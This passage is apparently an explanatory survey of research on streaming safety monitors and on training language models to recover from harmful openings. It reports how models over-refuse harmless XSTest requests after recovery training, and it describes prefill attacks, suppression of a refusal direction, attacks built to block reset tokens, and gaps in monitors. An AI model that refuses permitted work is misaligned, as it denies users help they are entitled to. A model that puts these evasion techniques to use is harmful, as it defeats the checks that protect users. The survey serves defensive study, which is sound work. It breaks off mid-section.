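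The largest version scored 97.5 out of 100 on a measure that averages performance on harmful and harmless answers. An ordinary classifier of the same size, trained on complete answers but applied to partial ones, scored 78.6. Most of its errors were false alarms, so a classifier evidently needs specific training to judge unfinished text.

On average, Li and colleagues' monitor stopped harmful answers after reading 18 percent of the text. This figure measures how far into the answer the monitor stopped it, not how long the monitor took to detect harm once it began. In a 300-token answer, stopping at 18 percent means stopping at token 54, which lets through 44 tokens of harmful text if the harm began at token 10 but none if it would have begun at token 60. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a rival monitor and a hand-checked test set, found substantial noise in the word labels.

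For Qwen3Guard's streaming version, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues located the start of the harm with a method like a prefill test. They cut a harmful answer after each token and had several models continue it. A token became a candidate if the version of Qwen3Guard that reads whole answers judged at least 85 percent of the finished texts unsafe or controversial. Because models might write something harmful even from a harmless opening, a second language model then checked whether the text up to that token was already unsafe. The researchers marked the first token to pass both checks as the onset and gave every token after it the same harmful label.

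The streaming version scored about two points lower than the whole-answer version on standard tests. In nearly 86 percent of 813 answers, its first alarm fell within the sentence where human readers thought the harm began. Detection was harder in reasoning, where an alarm came within the first 128 tokens in about 67 percent of 569 cases.

The streaming version also needs much less compute on long answers, because it processes each token only once. A whole-answer guard model that rereads everything after each new 32 tokens would process about 162,000 tokens to check a 3,200-token answer.

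*Run One, Get Two* (2026) compared three monitors on the same 813 answers. One was the paper's own monitor, ToRA, which is meant to add almost no overhead to a model running on a user's computer.

| Monitor | Unsafe answers detected, 5% false-alarm budget | Median delay, 5% budget | Median delay, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
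| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 12 tokens |

All three monitors detected harm more slowly when they were set to raise fewer false alarms. Their ranking varies by test, though, and SingProbe did best on its own developers' test set. In a small trial, ToRA detected about as many harmful answers without labels for where the harm began, but its median delay rose to 25 tokens. Such labels seem to improve a monitor's speed more than the amount of harm it detects.

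The delays in the table are short, so missed answers matter more than late alarms. Suppose every unsafe answer contained 100 harmful tokens and every detected one had the median delay. At the 5 percent budget, about 21 percent of all harmful tokens would get through with either Qwen3Guard-Stream or ToRA, mostly in answers that never triggered an alarm.

### Monitors that read internal activity

A probe can reuse activations the model has already computed, so checking every token takes very little extra compute. The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* detected harm thousands of tokens into an answer. Companies have since tested probes on real traffic, where nearly all requests are harmless and even a low false-alarm rate affects many people.

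*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to the 2025 system, built to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. In December 2025 the researchers ran the system on live traffic in a *shadow deployment*, which records a system's verdicts without enforcing them. It flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false-alarm rate was at most 0.05 percent.

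Cunningham and colleagues also measured a version of the earlier design that refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, so this is a smaller improvement than it appears next to the earlier 0.38 percent. The reduction in computing is clearer, since the new system adds only 3.5 percent as much as that version did.

Their probe needs sustained evidence before it raises an alarm. During training, they averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens. Suppose the score is −4 on harmless tokens and +4 on harmful ones, and the alarm threshold is 0. A single harmless token that wrongly scores +20 raises the average only to −2.5, which doesn't trigger a false alarm. When harmful text begins, the average takes eight tokens to reach 0, which delays the alarm.

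Whole-answer labels cause a second problem, which bears directly on reversals. If two training answers open with the same refusal and only one goes on to help, an ordinary classifier learns to give the shared refusal a score of 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the training error at each token t by

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where z̄ is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1, a token with a score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore treat the refusal as harmless without penalty, provided that its score rises when the help begins.

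Their robustness tests count an attack as stopped if the alarm comes at any point, even on the last token, so they don't measure how quickly it comes. The paper acknowledges that this may make attacks look less successful than they are.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on the activations of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. To label separate parts of each conversation, they used a language model to divide agents' records into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and to judge each chunk in context. The probe carries a running memory from token to token and was trained on more than a million of these chunks.

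The thresholds were set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless records in a validation set. On new records, the probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful chunks, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, detected 72.7 percent. The probe flagged 5.44 percent of the harmless test records, many of which resembled misuse, and 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. At a stricter setting, it flagged 0.09 percent of those sessions. These false-alarm rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05 percent because such rates depend heavily on the traffic being monitored.

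The comparison with Kimi K3 also favours the probe, because the probe learned from the same labelling process that produced the test labels. The probe's advantage was less clear on single requests about cyberattacks. It caught 78.7 percent of harmful requests and flagged 5.7 percent of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5 percent and flagged 2.9 percent.

Running the probe on a separate graphics processor reduced the system's output by 0.6 percent with 64 simultaneous users. Running it on the same processors as the model reduced output by 4.8 percent and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

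Google has also added probes to Gemini in production, according to the acknowledgements in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Anthropic's interest in internal monitors now extends beyond detecting misuse by users. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that models increasingly reason without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

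### When the system ends the answer

When one of Anthropic's streaming classifiers stops a Claude model, the developer's program receives the stop reason "refusal", usually with the category of the suspected violation. Any text already sent stays in the response, so the developer has to decide whether to remove it from the user's screen. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that triggered the stop, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the refusals will continue.

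A refusal that Claude writes itself arrives as ordinary text. If a classifier stops the answer, the request still returns the same status as a successful one, so a developer who tracks only errors would miss it. Developers can also have a different Claude model retry the request automatically. If the second model helps, a carelessly kept log could show a refusal followed by compliance, although neither model switched from one to the other.

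DeepSeek's chatbot removed text that users had already seen. Zoe Kleinman of the BBC, quoted by Mind Matters, reported on January 27, 2025 that the chatbot sometimes began to answer a question about the Tiananmen Square protests, then deleted the answer and suggested changing the subject. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers describe asking for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. Several names appeared, but the whole text vanished as the chatbot began to write the name of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Peace Prize.

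These deletions concern political censorship, but they illustrate the technical point. A language model can only add tokens, so other software must have removed the text already on the screen. The model had been answering the question, and nothing in the deletion indicates that it would have stopped.

When a monitor halts an answer, the log can't show whether the model would have stopped by itself, and this can badly distort estimates of recovery. Suppose 100 answers begin harmfully, and the model would stop by itself in 30 of them. A monitor halts 90 of the answers first, regardless of how they would have ended, and the model recovers in 3 of the other 10. Counting every halt as a refusal gives 93 recoveries in 100 answers. If the log records halts separately from the model's own refusals, the recovery rate can be calculated from only the 10 answers that were not halted, which gives the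 correct rate of 30 percent.

A real monitor has more time to stop an answer when the model recovers late than when it recovers early, so the answers that finish overrepresent early recoveries. Researchers could better estimate how often models recover by letting a private copy of the model continue each answer from the point where it was cut off. To do this, they need a log of what ended each answer, at which token, and how much text the user had received by then.

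### Which monitors could recognise a reversal

Unlike a monitor that checks only the prompt, one that keeps checking after the answer's opening could in principle catch a model that refuses and then complies. But the detection rates above combine all kinds of harmful answers, and harm may be harder to detect after an opening refusal. Qwen3Guard's streaming labels, for instance, depend on verdicts from its whole-answer version, so they could pass on any tendency that version has to treat refusing words as a sign of safety.

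Li and colleagues give an example close to refuse-then-comply, in which an answer condemns a crime as illegal and damaging, then says "However" and offers a guide to committing it. Their monitor gives weight to words like this, which come just before the harmful content. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also began its switch from complying to refusing with "However", so the word can signal a change without indicating its direction.

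Telling a recovery from continued harm is harder, because the monitor's score must be able to fall again.

| Monitor | What its training labels mark | Could its score show a recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues' classifier | The whole answer | No, if it keeps the highest score so far |
| Li and colleagues' monitor | Words in harmful sentences | Token scores can fall, but the count of harmful tokens can't |
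| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Everything after the first harmful token | Unlikely, since a later refusal has the harmful label too |
| Cunningham and colleagues' probe | The whole exchange | The average can fall, but the labels don't mark where harm ends |
| Alfano and colleagues' probe | Each chunk separately | Yes, by design |

Alfano and colleagues want the score to rise on a harmful request, fall if the model refuses, and rise again if the model later helps. In three matched comparisons, their probe was better at locating harm when each chunk was labelled separately, but better at deciding whether a record contained any harm when the whole record had one label. The probe was still better at detecting harmful requests than harmful help, although detecting a reversal depends on recognizing the help.

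A score can fall at the right moment even if the model hasn't refused, because the model may have moved to a harmless part of the task or finished the harmful part. A monitor would need to measure refusal separately, as the segment scheme for finished answers does. The refusal direction is a doubtful basis for that measurement, since the signal along it can rise while a model keeps complying.

Most deployed monitors also stop the answer at the first alarm, so developers can't see whether the model would have recovered. To study recoveries, a developer would have to let the monitor keep scoring the answer privately after the user's stream has ended.

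With agents, the most important thing is to raise the alarm before the next tool call runs. Alfano and colleagues therefore let a chunk contain both a harmful call and the reasoning that leads to it, so an alarm during the reasoning counts as correct.

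## Training models to recover partway through an answer

Recovery training tries to make the model itself stop a harmful answer, whereas a live monitor can only stop it from outside. It adds examples that ordinary safety training leaves out, in which an answer begins to comply and then switches to a refusal.

This idea was proposed informally in 2023, soon after Meta released Llama 2 and before the papers that tested it. The proposal was to cut off harmful sample answers at several random points and follow each cut with a change of mind. Its author expected this to defeat simple prefills and thought it might also help models correct factual mistakes, but expected it to need more training than usual because the examples go against a model's tendency to continue what it has started.

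### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues turned this idea into a training method in 2024. Each of their *recovery examples* combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The example includes only the first k tokens of h, followed directly by r, even if h is cut off mid-sentence.

They draw k at random. Half the time it is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. About 30 percent of the draws therefore cut deeper than 40 tokens. Training then lowers

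$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term makes the refusal likely after the harmful opening. The opening serves only as context, so the model isn't trained to write it. The second term uses harmless requests x′ with the original model's answers y′, so that the model keeps its usual behaviour. With α = 0.2, the second term has four times the weight of the first.

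The researchers applied this to the chat version of Llama 2, using only 256 recovery examples.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 harmful tokens supplied | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 harmful tokens supplied | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for altered requests, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automated search for altered requests, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
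| Unusual sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Unusual sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

*Attack success rates for Llama 2 before and after recovery training.*

All four prefill lengths fall within the range used in training, so the first four rows show that the model learned what it was trained to do. The other rows are better evidence of a general improvement, because the training included neither altered requests nor unusual sampling, yet attack success still fell by about half or more in each case. The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions in harmful answers, as expected if training affected more than the first few tokens.

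The training slightly lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of everyday instructions. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent. But everyday instructions rarely sound dangerous, so this test could easily miss a rise in over-refusal.

### A refusal at every position

In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan and colleagues argued that one switch per example is too few. Their training objective adds a second term:

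$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k})\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|}\log P_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})\Big]$$

The first term resembles Qi and colleagues' method, except that the harmful answer can be cut off at any point. The second term trains the model to give "sorry" a high probability at every position in that answer. For a harmful answer of 200 tokens, the first term gives the model one example of switching to a refusal, and the second gives it 200. The second term covers only the word "sorry", so the model has to learn how to complete the refusal from the first.

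The researchers trained two sizes each of Llama 3 and Mistral on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary examples. People judged the models' answers under six kinds of attack. Against a version trained from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, attacks succeeded 8.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.6 percent after standard safety training. The two versions had almost the same average scores for mathematics, general knowledge and everyday instructions, at 81.4 and 81.9.

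When applied to Meta's own safety-trained version of that model, the method reduced attack success from 34.9 to 2.2 percent, but the average helpfulness score fell slightly, from 89.3 to 87.0. The three helpfulness tests don't measure whether a model trained to say "sorry" so readily would interrupt harmless answers about dangerous subjects.

On the 70-billion-parameter model, an attack that disrupted the normal chat format succeeded 25.0 percent of the time against Qi and colleagues' method and 4.0 percent against the new one. Another attack, which disguised the request as a programming task, succeeded 21.5 percent of the time against the new method and at least 73.0 percent against every competing method. A disguised request contains little to trigger a refusal at the start, so a refusal triggered by the answer itself should help most in such cases. None of the six attacks was designed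 to suppress the late "sorry", so they don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it.

### Learning from pairs of answers

In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) first tested how well existing models recover. They gave each model the opening of a harmful answer, marked as the model's own words, and checked whether the model turned away from the harmful answer. The ten models varied in this ability.

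*Course-Correction* used 750,000 pairs of synthetic answers to teach models to prefer a timely correction. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2 became better at recovering partway through an answer.

A common way to learn from such pairs is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training lowers

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

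where π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before training, β sets how strongly training penalises departures from that copy, and σ converts a number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

In this formula, the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a harmful y⁻ provides a training signal at every depth, which a set of plain refusals can't do. If both answers begin with the same 30 harmful tokens, the contributions of those tokens cancel. The comparison then depends only on what follows, and doesn't directly reward the model for beginning harmfully.

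### Discarding the draft

An ordinary recovery leaves the harmful opening in the answer. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave the model a special reset token. When the model writes this token, it starts a new answer, and the software removes everything before the token from the output. The discarded draft stays in the model's context, where it may help the model recognise what went wrong.

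Training had two stages. Each example in the first stage began with the opening of an unsafe answer, chosen by trying random openings until a guard model judged one harmful. The model learned to follow that opening with the reset token and a safe answer. The second stage used DPO with two kinds of pairs, which trained the model to reset rather than finish an unsafe answer, and to finish a safe answer rather than abandon it for an unsafe one.

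The Llama model reset on only 0.2 percent of harmful test requests after the first stage, but on 49.9 percent after DPO. The table compares reset training with standard training, both starting from base models and using the same data.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B, standard | Gemma 2 2B, reset | Llama 3 8B, standard | Llama 3 8B, reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
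| Harmful prefill | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| Automated search for altered requests | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Automated rewriting of known attacks | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| Attack adapted to prevent resets | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |

*Share of requests that led to an unsafe answer.*

The adapted attack had full access to the model and tried to keep the reset token unlikely at every position, using about four times the usual computing budget per request. It still succeeded less often than the automated rewriting of known attacks, which did not account for resets. The 21.0 percent figure is therefore not an upper limit on what an informed attacker could achieve.

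Resets also helped with ordinary random sampling, where the software doesn't always choose the most likely token. With ten attempts per request, the standard Llama model gave at least one unsafe answer to 66 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 16 percent for the reset model.

On a conversation test scored out of ten, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. On harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and the system produced 12 percent less useful text per second. Making resets slightly less likely removed most of this delay with little loss of safety. In tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

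The Llama model reset on about half the harmful requests, which is puzzling because the standard version answered only about 5 percent of them unsafely. Zhang and colleagues recognise that some resets discard a safe draft, and in their example the model resets after the single word "Sure". The model may also have become more willing to start an unsafe draft because it can withdraw it. Grading the discarded drafts would show how many resets each explanation accounts for.

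### Removing only the harmful part

Discarding everything is wasteful if a model has written several pages of good code and one offensive remark. In *BSAFE* (short for "backtracking for safety"), Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to go back only as far as the problem.

After writing a harmful passage, the model writes a special token, repeats the passage exactly so that software can find it, writes a second special token, and gives a safe replacement. It then continues the answer. If a 500-token answer ended with a harmful 20-token sentence, repeating and replacing that sentence would take about 42 extra tokens, while a reset would discard all 500.

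The researchers built 128,000 examples in which an answer starts well and turns harmful at one or more points. They tested models on 100 answers with a harmful passage in the middle, and Google's Gemini 2.0 graded the continuations. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 continued harmfully in 52 percent of cases after ordinary instruction training, 45 percent with resets and 9 percent with the new method. On the harmful openings from Qi and colleagues' prefill test, the new method reduced the rate from 61.0 to 5.7 percent. Scores on two mathematics tests changed by at most half a point.

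The comparison with resets may favour BSAFE, because the 100 test answers follow the same pattern as its training examples. BSAFE also suits harms such as insults, which can be removed to leave a useful answer, better than it suits dangerous instructions. If the user asked for dangerous instructions, every remaining step may still contribute to the harm, in which case the whole answer should be removed.

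### What the user has already seen

Recovery is a second line of defence for when a model fails to refuse at the start, so it comes after some of the harm. In the invented five-step answer, the user has already seen two steps when the model stops, but without recovery the model would give all five. This benefit depends on the training not making harmful openings more common. Qi and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues reduce that risk by leaving the harmful text out of what the model learns to imitate.

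Resets seem to answer the objection completely, but only if the user hasn't seen the draft. Zhang and colleagues discard the draft once the model has finished writing, which works when the user receives the whole answer at once. Most chatbots, however, show text as the model writes it. A service could hold back the latest 40 tokens, as in the Qwen3Guard test, but if the model reset after 100 tokens, the user would already have seen 60 of them, or about three sentences. The service could remove those sentences from the screen, as DeepSeek's chatbot did, but the user might already have read or copied them.

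Holding back the full answer would prevent this, but users would wait longer. BSAFE needs similar care because the model writes the harmful passage twice. Neither method can keep a draft hidden from users who run an open-weight model themselves, since they control the software that discards text.

### Deeper than the training examples

Another objection is that a model may recover only as far into an answer as its training examples went. Results in *Any-Depth Alignment* partly support this, since the recovery-trained models refused only about half the time after 500-token prefills.

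Yuan and colleagues set no fixed limit on depth and can cut a harmful answer at any point, but no cut can be deeper than the longest harmful answer in the training data. Another possible weakness is that recovery examples often break off mid-sentence. Kim, Park and Choi found that training models to refuse this abruptly generalised poorly to new cases.

### Recovery training on other models

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, which proposes a rival method, provides the most useful later test of Qi and colleagues' recovery training. It applied the training to five models, then measured the average success rate of six attacks and the share of 50 XSTest requests that each model answered. These requests sound alarming but are harmless, so over-refusal is most likely to appear there.

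| Model | Attack success: original | Attack success: recovery training | Attack success: fail-closed | Harmless answered: original | Harmless answered: recovery training | Harmless answered: fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 30% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 98% | 26% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 98% | 40% | 88% |
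| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 39.6% | 4.6% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 9.0% | 1.1% | 94% | 98% | 96% |

After recovery training, attacks rarely succeeded against three of the five models, but those models also refused most of the harmless XSTest requests. The training caused no over-refusal in the larger Gemma model but barely improved its safety. Only the Qwen model became much safer without refusing more harmless requests.

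These results make over-refusal the most serious objection. The results include Llama 2, the model Qi and colleagues used, so AlpacaEval probably missed the problem. The trained models still answered at least 95 percent of ordinary requests, which is consistent with this explanation. Scores for longer conversations also fell in four of the five models, by 1.0 to 2.8 points out of 10.

The Qwen result suggests that over-refusal isn't inevitable. The amount and kind of harmless training data probably matter. The fail-closed models were trained on 200 other XSTest requests, which taught them to answer requests of this type, so their lead over recovery training on XSTest is hard to interpret. Recovery training might also cause less over-refusal if it included harmless requests that sound alarming, each answered in full.

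### More than one way to refuse

In engineering, a *fail-closed* system stays safe when part of it breaks, like a valve that shuts when the power goes out. The paper calls current models fail-open, because removing a single refusal direction can be enough to make them comply.

Its training method works in rounds. Each round finds a direction that causes refusal in the current model, removes it along with every direction found so far, and trains the model to refuse without them. If the columns of Q_k are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the first k directions, the removal changes an activation h as follows:

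$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

The model has to learn a new way to produce refusals in each round. After ten rounds, removing all ten directions from Llama 3 raised attack success only from 0 to 1 percent. In a variant that removed only the latest direction in each round, attack success rose to 97 percent, so the model had kept producing refusals in ways it had already learned.

The larger Gemma model's dependence on a single refusal direction helps explain why recovery training failed on it. The training taught the model when to refuse, but an attack could still suppress activity along that direction. One attack reduced this activity by 96.4 percent and succeeded 82.0 percent of the time both before and after the training. Restoring the activity lowered the attack's success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80.0 percent.

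Fail-closed training also more than halved the average success rate of prefills, but Llama 3 was an exception. Attacks that changed only the request had their lowest average success rate against Llama 3 among the five models, at 0.5 percent, yet prefills still succeeded against it between 83.5 and 87.5 percent of the time. A model can therefore have several independent routes to refusal and still fail to use any of them once an answer has begun.

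### Training the later tokens directly

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, offer an explanation for shallow alignment. They argue that the training signal weakens at later positions, so safety training changes the first tokens and leaves the rest unfinished. To locate the unfinished parts, they look for *base-favoured tokens*, which the base model considers more likely than the safety-trained model does:

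$$\mathcal{B}_t = \{\,v : \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\}$$

Most of these tokens are punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful terms. Harmful contexts had more of them than harmless ones, both at the start of the answer (45 compared with 30) and later (35 compared with 25).

The counts alone don't show that learning is incomplete. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so if the two models differ, there must be some base-favoured tokens. The count was also highest at the start, where safety training has its largest effect.

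An intervention gives better evidence. When the researchers lowered the scores of these tokens at every step, the success of four-token prefills against Llama 3.1 fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, with little change on most tests of ability. This requires running the base model alongside the trained one, so they built the same correction into training. The model learns from a teacher whose score for each token is

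$$1.2 \times \text{aligned score} - 0.2 \times \text{base score}$$

If safety training had lowered a token's score from 4 to 2, the teacher's score would be 1.6, a little further in the same direction. In harmful contexts, an additional penalty discourages tokens that the base model favours.

| Model | Prefill success before | Prefill success after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
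| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Bach and colleagues found that Qi and colleagues' recovery training did almost as well on Llama 2, with 0.8 percent. The older method's result against prefills therefore still holds for the model it was designed for, but the newer models were harder to protect.

The gains don't establish why training affects later tokens less. The signal may weaken at those positions, but a simpler explanation is that ordinary refusal training never includes harmful text there. The new method adds such text, so it should help under either explanation.

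### Pushing harmful text down at every depth

A 2026 result suggests that training can reach deep into an answer without any recovery examples. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used DPO on ordinary pairs of safe and unsafe answers but changed the order. To rank the pairs, they had the untrained model answer each request and compared its answer ŷ with the two in the pair:

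$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^-})$$

Here, e is a list of numbers representing an answer's meaning. A high m means the model already answers much like the safe example, so the pair is easy. Training moved from easy to hard pairs in three stages. After each stage, the current model became the new reference in the DPO formula, so the next stage built on what the model had already learned.

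The researchers started mainly from versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 without built-in safeguards, so nearly all the safety they measured came from their own training. They then checked how far training had reduced the probability of each token in 200 unsafe answers:

$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{untrained}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{trained}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Between tokens 20 and 100, standard DPO lowered the log-probability of harmful tokens by an average of 3.3, making a typical harmful token about 27 times less likely. Staged training lowered it by an average of 9.0, making a typical harmful token about 8,100 times less likely.

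The success rate of prefill attacks also fell, from 41.6 to 29.1 percent for Llama, from 60.0 to 23.5 percent for Qwen and from 34.2 to 15.3 percent for Yi. The attacks that still succeeded show the limits of the token measurement, which measures how unlikely one particular harmful text became, but not whether the model would refuse or give the same help in other words.

Kumar and colleagues report almost no over-refusal on XSTest, and scores on two general tests changed by at most about 3 points. These results look better than those from the rerun of recovery training, but the starting models and graders differed. Their measurements stop at token 128, and the prefills in the fail-closed study stopped at token 25, so it is still unknown how these newer methods perform hundreds of tokens into an answer.

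### Safety that later training can undo

Developers often train a finished model further, which can remove its ability to recover while leaving its opening refusals intact. Sel and colleagues trained their Gemma 2 model on 100 harmful examples, using Qi and colleagues' method of protecting only the first few tokens. In an ordinary test, 5.3 percent of the model's answers were harmful, but with a prefill the rate was 80.3 percent.

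Their alternative keeps the model close to its earlier version at any point in the answer where that version would probably have backtracked. With this protection, the rates were 3.3 percent without a prefill and 7.7 percent with one. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse and then comply, so an opening refusal is weak evidence that the model will keep refusing.

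## Training reasoning models to recover from bad reasoning

A reasoning model that has begun planning a harmful answer can still switch to refusing before it starts the answer. If the service hides the reasoning, the user sees only the refusal. A model that switches to refusing partway through its answer has usually already shown the user some harmful content.

Reasoning can also lead a model to help with a request it has already identified as dangerous. Models tend to follow whatever reasoning they are given. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning about harmful requests. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 normally answered safely 72.2 percent of the time, but only 35.1 percent of the time when it continued from an opening by the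 least safe model in its family.

### Starting from supplied mistakes

Peng and colleagues based a training method, RECAP, on this weakness. It starts some of the model's practice attempts from flawed reasoning and rewards the model if the final answer is still good.

For each harmful request, a weakly safeguarded model wrote five pieces of reasoning, and the researchers chose one that a guard model classified as unsafe, if there was one. For harmless requests, the flawed reasoning came from a model they had trained to refuse too much. They cut each piece at 500 words and used it to start the reasoning for half of the safety-related requests. The model being trained then wrote the rest of the reasoning and an answer, 16 times per request.

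The reward depended only on the request and the final answer. A guard model scored the safety of answers to harmful requests, and another model scored whether answers to harmless requests were helpful. The training set had 1,000 requests of each kind and 3,000 mathematics problems, which had no flawed openings. As with recovery examples for ordinary answers, training did not teach the model to write the flawed opening. But the model also had no written refusal to imitate, so it had to work out how to recover on its own.

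The invented episode below has four attempts at one harmful request, all from the same flawed opening. A safe answer earns 1 and a harmful answer earns 0. Training then compares each reward with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

| Attempt | Reasoning after the flawed opening | Final answer | Reward R | Advantage A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises the harm and decides to refuse | Refuses | 1 | +1 |
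| 2 | Continues the harmful plan | Helps | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Continues the harmful plan | Helps | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Continues the harmful plan | Refuses | 1 | +1 |

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Training makes the tokens the model wrote in attempts 1 and 4 more likely and those in attempts 2 and 3 less likely. Attempt 4 gets the same reward as attempt 1, although its reasoning never recovered.

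Without the flawed opening, a model that already refuses such requests might earn a reward of 1 on all four attempts. Every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing. A flawed opening makes some attempts fail, so the model can learn as long as it sometimes recovers.

### What supplied mistakes taught

Peng and colleagues trained two distilled models, a Llama with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen with 14 billion. The table gives the Llama results. Ordinary reward training used the same data and algorithm but without flawed openings.

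| Test | Original model | Ordinary reward training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Plain harmful requests, flawed opening | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Disguised harmful requests, WildJailbreak | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Disguised harmful requests, Fortress | 60.8% | 68.9% | 86.8% |
| Harmless requests, XSTest | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Competition mathematics, AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

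*Share of safe answers to harmful requests, helpful answers to harmless ones, and problems solved within 16 tries.*

Ordinary reward training was nearly enough for plain harmful requests. The WildJailbreak and Fortress results are more informative, because those tests supplied no reasoning and RECAP still did much better than ordinary reward training. When the reasoning began badly, the reset tokens described earlier did worse than ordinary reward training, and 67.5 percent of answers were safe.

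RECAP's effect on over-refusal is less certain. Ordinary reward training scored 78.0 percent on XSTest in this set-up, but 89.2 percent when the guard model gave a pass or fail, and 90.4 percent in a run without mathematics problems. With the larger Qwen model, ordinary reward training and RECAP both scored 96.8 percent. Much of RECAP's lead on harmless requests may therefore come from the set-up.

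In further experiments on the Llama model, Peng and colleagues used flawed openings only for harmful requests and varied one choice at a time. The opening's content mattered most. The share of safe answers on WildJailbreak was 89.5 percent after training with unsafe openings, 63.4 percent with none, and 33.9 percent with safe ones. If the supplied reasoning already leads to a refusal, the model can earn the reward by continuing it, without correcting anything.

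The WildJailbreak score peaked at 85.8 percent when 75 percent of the harmful requests were paired with flawed openings, then fell to 80.4 percent when all of them were, perhaps because the model was no longer trained to start well. Helpful answers on XSTest fell from 96.0 to 89.8 percent as that share rose from 25 to 100 percent. Longer openings improved safety up to 500 words, but at 700 words the WildJailbreak and XSTest scores both fell.

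### Starting from the model's own mistakes

*Self-ReSET* collects flawed openings from the model while it trains:

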